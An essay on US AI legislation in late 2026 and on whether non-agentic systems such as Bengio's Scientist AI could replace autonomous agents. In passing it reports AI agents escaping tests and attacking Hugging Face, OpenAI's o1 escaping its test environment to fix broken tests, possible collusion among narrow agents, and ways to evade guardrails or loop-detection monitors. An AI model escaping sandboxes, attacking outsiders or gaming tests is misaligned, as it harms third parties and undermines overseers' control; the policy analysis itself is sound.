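On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Stronger bills appeared within weeks. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs' office complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. A discussion draft followed two weeks later. Around the same time, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act.

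*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models. They would also let the government block dangerous models.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
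| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | A company needs approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors | Both parties | Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan, a Democrat |
| Status on 4 December | Discussion draft | Introduced | Revised version of a July bill |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let federal officials limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development. Officials could therefore forbid a company from having AI agents do all of its research without people. That would limit autonomous operation, but only for this one use of agents.

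The costly parts of the SAFE AI Act would also come last. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Legislators made similar choices after the *Exxon Valdez* and in the Montreal Protocol. This order is understandable, since an emergency power costs companies nothing until someone uses it, while a testing regime costs them money every week. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem, because agents could change a great deal in 18 months.

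None of the bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Trahan's July bill would have overridden them. The Hugging Face breach cannot explain why she changed her mind, because it happened before she introduced that bill. Winning the House is a better explanation, since she would no longer need to offer as much to Republicans or the industry. Lau and colleagues say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes.

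The elections do not guarantee a law. Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on which ideas could make it into a final bill.

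Still, Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect make the administration's current approach official. If they are right, companies already treat the supposedly voluntary pre-release review as nearly mandatory, and the government's policy is stricter in practice than in its documents.

### Weighing speed against cost

Legislators reacted to the breach within two days, and the White House reacted to the visa applications within one day. The cost of restricting agents did not change that quickly, so the incidents must have determined when these announcements came.

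But introducing a bill takes a legislator almost no effort. Mass shootings led to 15 per cent more gun bills, with no clear increase in laws that tightened gun controls. The cost-driven model is about when restrictions pass, so a flurry of bills after an incident is consistent with it. No restriction on agents had passed Congress by early December, and the measures in force were cheap, voluntary or both.

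That doesn't count heavily against the crisis-driven model either, because less than five months had passed since the breach. Congress took about eight months to pass a drug law after the elixir deaths, and more than a year to respond to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

These events should change anyone's mind very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking the two models equally likely. She puts the chance of several bills within weeks of such a breach at 80 per cent if crises decide and 60 per cent if cost does, so seeing the bills raises her confidence in the crisis-driven model from 50 to 57 per cent. She puts the chance of no restriction by December at 70 per cent if crises decide and 90 per cent if cost does, so seeing none lowers her confidence to 51 per cent.

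The reasons officials gave are better evidence for the cost-driven model. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, argued in October that slowing down would not stop other countries from advancing. In the same interview he favoured audits and wanted companies to notify the government about problems. He accepted the less burdensome measures and rejected a slowdown because it would put the US at a disadvantage against rivals. The incidents seem to have increased the burden the administration would accept, from almost none in February to that of an audit in December.

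### Other causes

Growing capabilities may have produced both the incidents and the rules. Agents that can work for days without help can do more damage when they go wrong, and they would worry legislators even if nothing had gone wrong. Schiff's September newsletter, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, mentions researchers losing control of agents, but gives at least as much space to expert warnings and the speed of progress. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to the July letter from employees of AI companies, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, so at least one bill was not prompted by an incident. The June executive order and the first draft of the FRONTIER Act also came before the breach.

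The elections are also hard to separate from the incidents. In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, and the agents' attacks probably contributed to that. But the exit poll that found AI weighing heavily on voters asked about data centres in the same question, so some of those voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. The mood in Washington had started to change before anyone voted. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who thought in mid-October that political momentum had moved significantly towards safety since July.

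Bullock was commenting on Anthropic's attempt to use that momentum. The company had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which provides for independent evaluators and would let the government block some models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it threatened imminent harm above thresholds like those in California's Senate Bill 53 (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage), through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The draft would also override some state laws.

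Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing it might close the policy window before Congress could do more. Stigler would expect this behavior from an industry that had decided some law was coming. Companies cannot stop an incident from opening a policy window, so they can prepare a bill in advance that would cost them little.

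Bullock was less critical of the draft. He thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, but saw a reason to limit emergency powers if presidents might abuse them against companies they disliked. In June, an executive branch order had cut off Anthropic's access to its best models for nearly three weeks, so the company had an obvious reason to want a judge involved.

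## How much of the work of AI agents non-agentic systems could do

The incidents of 2026 seem to have made the White House willing to accept rules about as burdensome as an audit. Limiting agents themselves would cost much more, unless non-agentic systems could do most of the same work. Researchers disagree about whether they could. Some doubt that an AI that never acts can become as capable as one that does, and others think having people act on its advice would be too slow and expensive.

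### What Scientist AI would do

Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. Theories get more weight the better they fit the data and the shorter their descriptions are. A theory whose description is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

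Suppose sales from an office vending machine doubled last week. Hot weather or a conference in the building could explain this. The system gives the weather theory 70 per cent weight and the conference theory 30 per cent. If sales are 80 per cent likely to stay high under the first theory and 10 per cent likely under the second, the overall probability that they stay high is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 59 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would answer 80 per cent, which is overconfident.

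The same averaging would make Scientist AI cautious when it checks an agent's actions. If a theory with a weight of 30 per cent implies a 50 per cent chance that a bank transfer is fraudulent, the overall chance is at least 15 per cent, even if the more likely theory implies no risk of fraud. A bank that blocked any transfer with more than a 1 per cent chance of fraud would stop this one.

### Why it might not acquire goals

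Bengio and colleagues think today's models pick up unwanted goals in two ways. Developers first train them to imitate the writing of humans, who have goals such as staying alive. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what its outputs achieve. They would instead score Scientist AI on how well it explains a fixed collection of data. Nothing that happened after it gave an answer would affect the score, so training would not favour answers that change the world.

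The developers would also label most text as a claim somebody made. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the system has to explain why they wrote it, and a shared false belief may be a better explanation than a flat Earth. A user could then ask whether the Earth is flat, rather than what a person would say about it.

Some predictions affect the events they describe. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, but they may leave their money there if the system forecasts that the bank will survive. Either forecast would turn out to be correct, so a hidden goal could determine which one the system gave. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the system what would happen if its forecast had no effect on the world.

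Others doubt that developers can keep goals out of a very capable system. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more agentic as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix some broken tests. But OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the example is also consistent with Bengio's explanation of where goals come from.

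### What LawZero has shown so far

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit developing Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. LawZero published a mathematical argument for this in July.

In that argument, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

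chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ k × r

Many possible predictors would score equally well in training. At any given score, at most a share r of them are dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most k. If r were one in a billion and k were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and his co-authors expect r to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers about safety. They expect k to be small because training never rewards harm. Nobody has yet confirmed these arguments by measuring r and k in a trained system.

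The proof does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. The paper also specifies what text labelling must achieve but gives no finished method. In an interview with 80,000 Hours before the paper came out, Bengio agreed that training a rough prototype was "the plan". He wanted to show with small models that his method improves honesty without reducing capability. In November, Be Giant still described Scientist AI as a system that researchers were building.

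The approach may be hard to scale up. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried its theory-generating methods only on narrow subjects, with neural networks much smaller than those in leading models. LawZero's July result concerns safety, and a perfectly safe predictor could still do little of the work that companies buy agents for.

Bengio's answer is to turn the predictor into an agent with similar guarantees. Wiblin, who interviewed him, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. If the new plan works, the best replacement for today's agents may be safer agents. That could make AI much less dangerous, but it would not reduce what people would lose by giving up autonomy. A restriction on all agents would also apply to LawZero's, unless legislators exempted agents with strong evidence of safety.

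Wiblin also reports that critics worry Scientist AI will arrive too late and that matching the leading models will cost too much. Bengio expects it to cost about as much to train as current models, but LawZero alone could not afford to train an agent of that size. He agreed that a company using Scientist AI to monitor an equally capable agent would need roughly twice the computing power, though he thinks a guardrail specialised in predicting harm could need less.

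### Gwern's case for agents

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued years earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that non-agentic systems, which he calls tool AIs, would lose out to agents for economic and technical reasons.

The economic reason is that people are slow, and waiting for them takes up a larger share of the time as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes nine minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to approve it. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If a better AI needs only six seconds, the job takes 66 seconds with approval and six without, so removing the person makes it eleven times as fast.

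High-speed trading is an extreme case. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Gwern doesn't find this surprising, because no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people checking trades.

People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. Gwern writes that by around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

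The technical reason is that a system can learn more if it chooses what to find out. Suppose one of the last 1,024 changes to a program introduced a fault. A system that chooses which versions to test can start with the middle one, then test the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and find the faulty change in ten tests. Ten tests of randomly chosen versions would leave about 170 possible changes on average. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool AI if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

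### Choosing without acting, and acting within limits

A system can choose a test without being able to run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a system that estimates probabilities can also design experiments, by identifying which result would most reduce its uncertainty. A programmer could then run the ten tests it recommended. Some of Gwern's other examples are choices made inside a computer, such as which data to train on, and a system can make these without access to a bank account or the internet. His technical argument is therefore stronger against systems that learn only from the data they happen to get than against non-agentic AI in general.

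The economic argument is harder to answer, but its strength depends on the job. A minute's delay is ruinous in high-speed trading but hardly matters for a building permit that takes three weeks.

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources, instead of one agent with broad goals. A company might use one service to read invoices, another to match them with orders and a third to prepare payments. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as writing that the importance of the dangers of agents is "assumed, not debated".

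Some of Drexler's services would be agents. A service that negotiates with suppliers, for example, takes a series of actions to reach a goal. These services would be safer mainly because each could do less. Bengio and colleagues likewise think narrow agents, such as one that runs laboratory equipment, might be safe enough, although several could collude.

People could also let AI act alone except when the stakes are high. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 33 hours a day, which is more than four full-time jobs. If only 20 of the actions could do serious damage, reviewing those would take 40 minutes.

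Gwern doubts that such oversight lasts. People who follow satellite navigation lose the ability to notice when it is wrong, and he sees signs that operators of military drones are starting to approve decisions without scrutiny. An agent may also do serious damage through many small actions that would not seem worth reviewing. Osogami's proposed cap on consecutive actions would help here because it counts minor actions too.

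Drexler's services and selective review are substitutes for unlimited autonomy, so they would reduce the cost of limits on autonomous operation more than the cost of a ban.

### Three jobs with a person at every step

The loss from giving up autonomy varies greatly from one job to another. The figures below are invented, but they show why.

| Job | With an agent | With a person carrying out every action |
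|---|---|---|
| One round of a biology experiment | 21 days | 22 days |
| A program that needs 40 rounds of testing | 80 minutes | 4 hours, and $240 more in wages |
| Paying 2,000 invoices | $200 a day | $3,200 a day |

**Answering a scientific question.** In the biology experiment, the cells take three weeks to grow whether an AI agent or a researcher is in charge. With a non-agentic system, a researcher needs an extra day to read the AI's proposal and set it up. That delay would matter more if robots could finish an experiment in an hour. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that biomedical tests are slow and costly, and that each only partly answers the question. She envisages AI that continuously reviews hypotheses as results come in, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. A non-agentic system could do much of that work.

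In mathematics, checking an answer often takes a computer very little computation. Zitnik writes that methods which generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on problems that had been open for decades. A person who spent five minutes checking each of 100,000 candidates would need about four years of full-time work. However, a fixed program can do the scoring without any access to the outside world, so even here mathematicians may not need an agent.

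**Writing and testing software.** An agent writes code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. In the example, each round takes two minutes. Having a programmer copy the code, run it and paste back the errors adds four minutes of the programmer's time to each round, at $90 an hour. The programmer can't do much else in the meantime.

Better predictions would save time. If a non-agentic system made few enough mistakes that the program needed only five rounds, the programmer would spend 20 extra minutes instead of 160. But large programs interact with other software in ways that are hard to predict, so somebody or something has to run them. Letting the AI run its own tests on an isolated computer would take little of the programmer's time, but that would make it an agent again, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI thought it had isolated.

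**Running a business process.** Suppose clerks working without AI take ten minutes to process an invoice and earn $30 an hour, so processing 2,000 invoices a day costs $10,000. A non-agentic system reads the invoices and recommends what to pay, at 10 cents per invoice. A clerk then spends three minutes checking and making each payment. The company saves about 70 per cent of what it would save with an agent.

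The company could get most of the other savings with a fixed rule. Ordinary software might pay any invoice below $500 that the AI rates as at least 99 per cent likely to be genuine. If clerks handled only the remaining tenth of invoices, the daily cost would fall to $500. Bengio and colleagues propose something similar, with any necessary actions put in separate code that people can inspect. But a fixed rule cannot settle a dispute over a missing delivery, so a company whose invoices often led to disputes would save less.

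These examples suggest that non-agentic AI could replace agents with the least loss in work that is routine or already slow. It would be least suited to long tasks in which each step depends on the result of the last. Software development is one such task, and AI companies depend on it for their own research, so they would probably resist restrictions on coding agents most strongly.

### How easily a predictor becomes an agent

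A non-agentic system can also be turned into an agent if a user repeatedly acts on its answers and reports the results, and a short program can automate that loop. In 2023 a developer released Auto-GPT, a free program that did this with OpenAI's GPT-4. It often got stuck, which suggests that a loop alone doesn't make a good agent, though the problem was as much with the model as with the loop.

*Tools want to become agents* argues that a non-agentic system might recommend turning itself into an agent. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The system is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to put it in charge.

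Bengio's plan for a safe agent also relies on predictors being easy to turn into agents. Once a predictor can estimate the chance that an action will achieve a goal, software can compare possible actions and take the most promising. But a system that searches hard for successful actions may find ones that the guardrail wrongly rates as harmless. Bengio would therefore train the guardrail together with the part that chooses actions, and reject actions when the estimate of harm is too uncertain. This could protect a careful developer from accidents, but Bengio accepts that somebody else could remove the guardrail.

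A better predictor therefore means countries give up less by accepting a restriction on agents, but it also makes the restriction easier to evade. In the earlier example of two rival countries, a substitute for agents lowered the detection rate needed to deter cheating to 55 per cent. Suppose inspectors used to catch 90 per cent of cheats but catch only half now that either country can turn its permitted systems into agents overnight. Cheating is then worth 5.5 on average and complying is worth 5, so the agreement fails even with the substitute.

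Enforcement would be easier if companies kept the systems on their own servers. A company could then look for rapid sequences of questions that each contain the result of the last step, since a person usually takes minutes to act on an answer and ask another question, while a loop may take seconds. A determined user could slow the loop down or spread it over several accounts, but a slower agent would be less useful. If people could download the systems, no company would see the questions, and regulators would have to rely on limiting particular actions, such as large bank transfers.

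### The comparison that is missing

Gwern's argument and Bengio's both leave out a measurement that legislators would need, which is the total cost and output of the same work with and without autonomy. Let V be the value of the work and K everything the company spends to produce it. The loss from giving up autonomy is then:

(V − K with an agent) − (V − K without one)

In the invoice example, V is the same either way, so the loss is $3,000 a day if a clerk makes every payment and $300 a day if a fixed rule makes most of them. K must include wages, computing, delays and the cost of correcting mistakes, because an agent that looks cheap may make many mistakes that its users have to correct. Harm to outsiders counts on the other side of the decision rule, among the dangers a restriction would prevent.

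A fair trial would use equally capable models and assign real jobs at random to three groups. Agents would work alone in the first group, people would approve only risky actions in the second, and people would carry out every action in the third. Reviewers would judge the results without knowing which group produced them. The trial would need to run for months, because companies may find cheaper ways to organise the work and people may become worse at checking it. Researchers would also need to repeat it as models improved, since a one-minute delay matters much more when the AI's part of the job takes six seconds than when it takes nine minutes.

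## What each explanation implies for the value of building alternatives

A trial like that would be expensive, and building a non-agentic system good enough to enter it would cost far more. The value of that spending depends on how likely governments are to restrict agents, how much an alternative would improve life under a restriction, and whether having an alternative makes a restriction more likely. A short formula separates these three factors.

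### Three sources of value

Let P be the chance that governments restrict AI agents over the next ten years, R the value of a world with the restriction, and N the value of a world without it. P0, R0 and N0 are these quantities if nobody builds the alternative, and P1, R1 and N1 are the quantities if somebody does.

Without the alternative, the expected value of the future is P0 × R0 + (1 − P0) × N0. With it, the expected value is P1 × R1 + (1 − P1) × N1. The gain from building the alternative is the second value minus the first.

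The difference is easier to understand in two steps. First, imagine that the alternative exists but the chance of a restriction is still P0. Restricted worlds improve by R1 − R0 and unrestricted ones by N1 − N0. Then let the chance move to P1. Some worlds that would have had no restriction, and would have been worth N1, now have one and are worth R1. Adding the steps together gives:

gain = P0(R1 − R0) + (P1 − P0)(R1 − N1) + (1 − P0)(N1 − N0)

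The first term is the hedge value and the second is the lever value. The third is the value without restrictions, such as from using a non-agentic system as a guardrail for agents that remain legal. A funder would still have to subtract the project's cost.

The lever value can be negative either because the alternative makes a restriction less likely or because the restriction leaves people worse off even with the alternative available.

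### The same project under three explanations

This example uses invented scores from 0 to 100 to rate each possible world. A world with unrestricted agents scores 30 whether or not the alternative exists, because companies keep using agents. A world with a restriction scores 40 without the alternative, because people are safer but lose much of what agents did for them. With the alternative, it scores 60.

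| | Chance of restriction without the alternative | Chance with it | Hedge value | Lever value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis-driven model | 20% | 20% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost-driven model | 10% | 30% | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Combined model | 12% | 28% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

Under the crisis-driven model, the alternative doesn't change the chance of a restriction. It improves the 20 per cent of futures that have one by 20 points each, for an expected gain of 4 points. Under the cost-driven model, only 10 per cent of futures improve by 20 points, which adds 2 points. But the alternative also raises another 20 per cent of futures from 30 points to 60, which adds 6.

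In the combined model, there is a 40 per cent chance of a crisis. Legislators restrict agents after 30 per cent of crises if there is no alternative and after 70 per cent if there is one, and they never do so in a quiet period. The chance of a restriction therefore rises from 0.4 × 0.3, or 12 per cent, to 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 per cent. If a crisis were twice as likely, both of these chances would double, and so would the gain, to 14.4. (The world as a whole would probably be worse off, because crises hurt people.)

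The cost-driven model doesn't always give the larger gain. If crises made a restriction 50 per cent likely, the hedge value alone would be 10. So a funder who is sure that cost doesn't affect the timing may still have a good reason to build an alternative.

### Whether the alternative would be ready in time

An alternative still in development when a crisis comes may not help legislators much. If crises arrive at random at an average rate of 0.25 a year, the chance of having none for t years is exp(−0.25t). An alternative that takes three years to build would therefore be ready before the first crisis with probability exp(−0.75), or about 47 per cent. If only the first crisis counted, the gain of 7.2 in the combined model would shrink to about 3.4. Halving the building time would raise the chance of being ready to 69 per cent.

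Later crises could provide further opportunities. At the same rate, there is an 83 per cent chance of at least one crisis in the seven years after the alternative is finished. There is only about a 9 per cent chance that the decade has crises but all of them come before the alternative is finished.

Still, a later policy window may be less useful than the first. Businesses will depend more on agents by then, and the public may have become used to incidents. Legislators who passed a weak law after the first crisis may feel they have dealt with the problem. But if they passed a strict law that companies are trying to loosen, a late alternative could help save it.

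Legislating also takes time, as it did after the elixir deaths and the *Exxon Valdez*, which gives developers longer to finish an alternative. If legislators need a year, the alternative will be ready for their vote as long as there is no crisis in the first two years, which has a 61 per cent chance. If a prototype were enough to persuade them to vote for a rule with an 18-month delay, like most of the SAFE AI Act, developers would only have to finish the alternative by the time the rule took effect. The chance of finishing by then is 88 per cent.

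A convincing prototype may therefore be worth more than its small size suggests. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio on his original plan for LawZero, which was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He thought a guardrail needed the full scale because it should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, but a system that checks invoices may not need to be that smart.

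### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technology development is the general strategy of developing safer technologies before more dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea, partly in response to his "technology completion conjecture", which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. If he is right, a dangerous technology will probably arrive eventually, but people may be able to influence what else exists by then.

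In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives vaccines as an example. He sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to begin before people invented vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

Sandberg distinguishes technologies that make a risky technology safer from substitutes that replace it. Non-agentic AI could be a guardrail for agents or a substitute for them. Its use as a guardrail would add to the value it has even without restrictions on agents, while its use as a substitute would have hedge value and perhaps lever value.

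Solar power is his main example of a substitute that governments and companies deliberately developed. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price to about 11 per cent of the original. Much of this improvement came from making and selling panels, so research grants alone would not have achieved it. Similarly, someone who wants to lower the cost of restraint could pay a few banks or government offices to use a non-agentic system early, so that developers can find out where it wastes clerks' time.

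Sandberg thinks the strategy works best when the safer technology is simple, acts directly on the problem and improves something that already exists. It is less promising for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict. An entirely new tool may also take too long to develop or never work. Scientist AI fits these criteria poorly, because it is a general-purpose system that requires a new way of training. A program that estimates whether a bank transfer is fraudulent fits them much better, because banks have used similar software for years.

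A good project needs only one funder who recognises its value. If ten funders each have a 20 per cent chance of backing it, the chance that at least one does is about 89 per cent. But a bad project is just as likely to be funded if each funder has a 20 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good one. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. Funders therefore have a reason to share their doubts before they pay for anything that might also help people build agents.

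The strategy also has a political advantage, because researchers usually resist limits on their work but welcome money for something new. Governments can be enthusiastic too. In February, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

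The crisis may have made the money easier to get, since LawZero's announcement mentions "recent incidents of systems crossing safety boundaries". But the Canadian and German ministers it quotes talk at least as much about technological sovereignty, and the money will pay for computing infrastructure in Canada and an office in Berlin. Their support is therefore weak evidence that either government plans to restrict agents, though it does suggest that some governments will pay for an alternative before they are willing to impose restrictions.

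Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, recommend that governments consider this strategy both when they fund research and when they regulate technology. The abstract of another version of the paper (2022) adds that the strategy can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, so missing the first policy window may not rule it out. A single funder can build an alternative alone, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that the full strategy, which includes delaying dangerous technologies, may need more coordination than governments can manage.

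### Promises that put off decisions

The alternative could also make restrictions less likely. A legislator who hears that safe AI is three years away may decide to wait for it, particularly if limiting agents now would upset companies in her state.

Something like this may have happened in climate policy. McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, follow international targets from the Rio summit in 1992 to the Paris Agreement in 2015. They argue that each new way of setting targets came with a promised technology, which made it easier to postpone expensive cuts in emissions. They call these technologies "technologies of prevarication".

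One of them was carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide at a power station and buries it. In the early 2000s, economic models began to include it because it allowed a cheaper and slower move away from coal. Energy companies found it easier to build new fossil-fuel power stations if the stations were "ready" for carbon capture equipment. The technology hardly got beyond research facilities. Modellers then added a version that would burn plants instead of coal and so remove carbon dioxide from the air. By that time, emissions had risen so far that the models could barely meet the targets without it.

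AI companies could make a similar promise. A company might advertise its agents as ready for a guardrail that doesn't exist yet, and ask legislators to wait until it does. This could cause delay even if the company made the promise in good faith, as McLaren and Markusson think scientists and modellers often did.

Their history can't show how much the promises mattered, because nobody knows what governments would have done without them. Cutting emissions was expensive and unpopular, so politicians might have found another reason to wait. Solar power was also a promise for much of this period, and it succeeded.

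Experiments have tested more directly whether a technological fix makes people complacent. For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner ran three experiments with a total of about 340,000 Facebook users, using advertisements for a large American environmental group. Some people saw a message about cutting emissions, and others saw one about removing carbon dioxide or about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If a technological fix made people complacent, those who read about one should have been less interested in the group.

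In the first experiment, 171,607 people saw an advertisement and 3,229 of them "liked" the group's page. Solar geoengineering made no significant difference when the message presented it as part of a sensible climate policy. Across the three experiments, Merk and Wagner found little sign that the technologies reduced or increased support, except when the message or the messenger was extreme.

Clicking "like" is very different from voting for a carbon tax, as the researchers acknowledge. The more serious limitation is that the public doesn't write the laws. Wagner himself told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?*, 2024) that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. Hearing about Scientist AI may not make voters less worried about agents, but a lobbyist for a company that sells agents could still use it to argue for delaying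 restrictions.

The promise of an alternative could do harm by making a restriction less likely. If the alternative works, the chance of a restriction would have to fall from 20 per cent to below 7 per cent to cancel the gain of 4 in the crisis-driven example. If the alternative never works, there is no gain, and a promise that cuts the chance of a restriction from 20 to 10 per cent causes a loss of 1, because 10 per cent of futures fall from 40 points to 30. A project that gains 4 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, even before counting what it costs.

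So it is important to find out early whether an alternative works. *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how research ended one exaggerated hope. Some scientists thought that adding iron to the ocean would make more algae grow, which would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Critics feared that even safe experiments would encourage governments to rely on the idea. Instead, more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether it worked, and policymakers turned to other methods.

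A funder could encourage the same honesty by agreeing with developers on tests and dates in advance and publishing the results, good or bad. Developers could also say publicly that legislators shouldn't wait for them. They may be reluctant to, because a developer who says its product is nearly ready will find it easier to raise money.

Delay is not always bad, however, because Scientist AI could also work as a guardrail. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes it as a babysitter for other AIs. If a guardrail made unrestricted agents safer, raising N1 from 30 to 40, the gain in the crisis-driven example would rise from 4 to 12. Even if legislators then felt less urgency and the chance of a restriction halved, the gain would still be 10, because a restriction matters less when agents are less dangerous.

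### Work that ends up helping agents

A guardrail that works might still not make the world safer. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* examines what would happen if researchers discovered a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and told every company about it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents the same model, concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough.

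Companies may respond to better safety by taking more risks. If companies run ten powerful agents, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of disasters is 0.2. If a guardrail cuts the risk from each agent to 1 per cent, and companies then feel comfortable running thirty, the expected number rises to 0.3.

The research could also make agents more capable. Bengio and colleagues say their safety guarantees do not rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. If a rival removed the guardrail and kept the predictor, the project would have improved the technology it was meant to replace.

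Suppose the project makes unrestricted agents more dangerous in this way and lowers N1 from 30 to 25. In the crisis-driven example, the hedge is still worth 4 points, but the other 80 per cent of futures each lose 5 points, which exactly cancels the gain. In the cost-driven example, the gain falls from 8 to 4.5. The alternative does better there because it leaves fewer futures unrestricted. A funder who thinks crises decide the timing should therefore worry more about leaks, and be more willing to pay for security or keep the most useful methods private.

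*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising developers who care about safety doesn't reliably make AI safer if they care only slightly more than their competitors do. A subsidy strengthens the careful developer, but it may also lead its rivals to hurry. This suggests favouring organisations that would use the money quite differently, such as a nonprofit with no agents to sell, over the most cautious of the companies racing to build agents.

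### When restrictions do more harm than good

The examples so far assume that restricting agents is a good idea. Some people think restrictions would slow medical research, protect large companies from competition or give governments too much power. A law on agents could also discourage useful products, as Hooper and Henderson think the 1962 drug law did.

If restrictions are harmful, an alternative can still reduce the damage. Suppose an unrestricted world scores 30, and a restricted one scores 10 without the alternative and 20 with it. In the crisis-driven example, the alternative is worth 2 because it halves the damage from a bad law that would have passed anyway. Under the cost-driven model, its value as a hedge is 1, but making a harmful law more likely subtracts 2, for a net loss of 1. Someone who opposes restrictions should therefore support an alternative only if they doubt that it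 will make restrictions much more likely.

The case for restrictions depends partly on what people do with the time they gain. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a regulator that controls how quickly a technology spreads. Slower spread gives people time to learn whether the technology is harmful and to develop protections. The paper also allows that harms may be harder to reduce once a technology is in wide use. If that is true of agents, restricting them before they spread further would be worth more, though it would be worth less if nobody used the time to make them safer.

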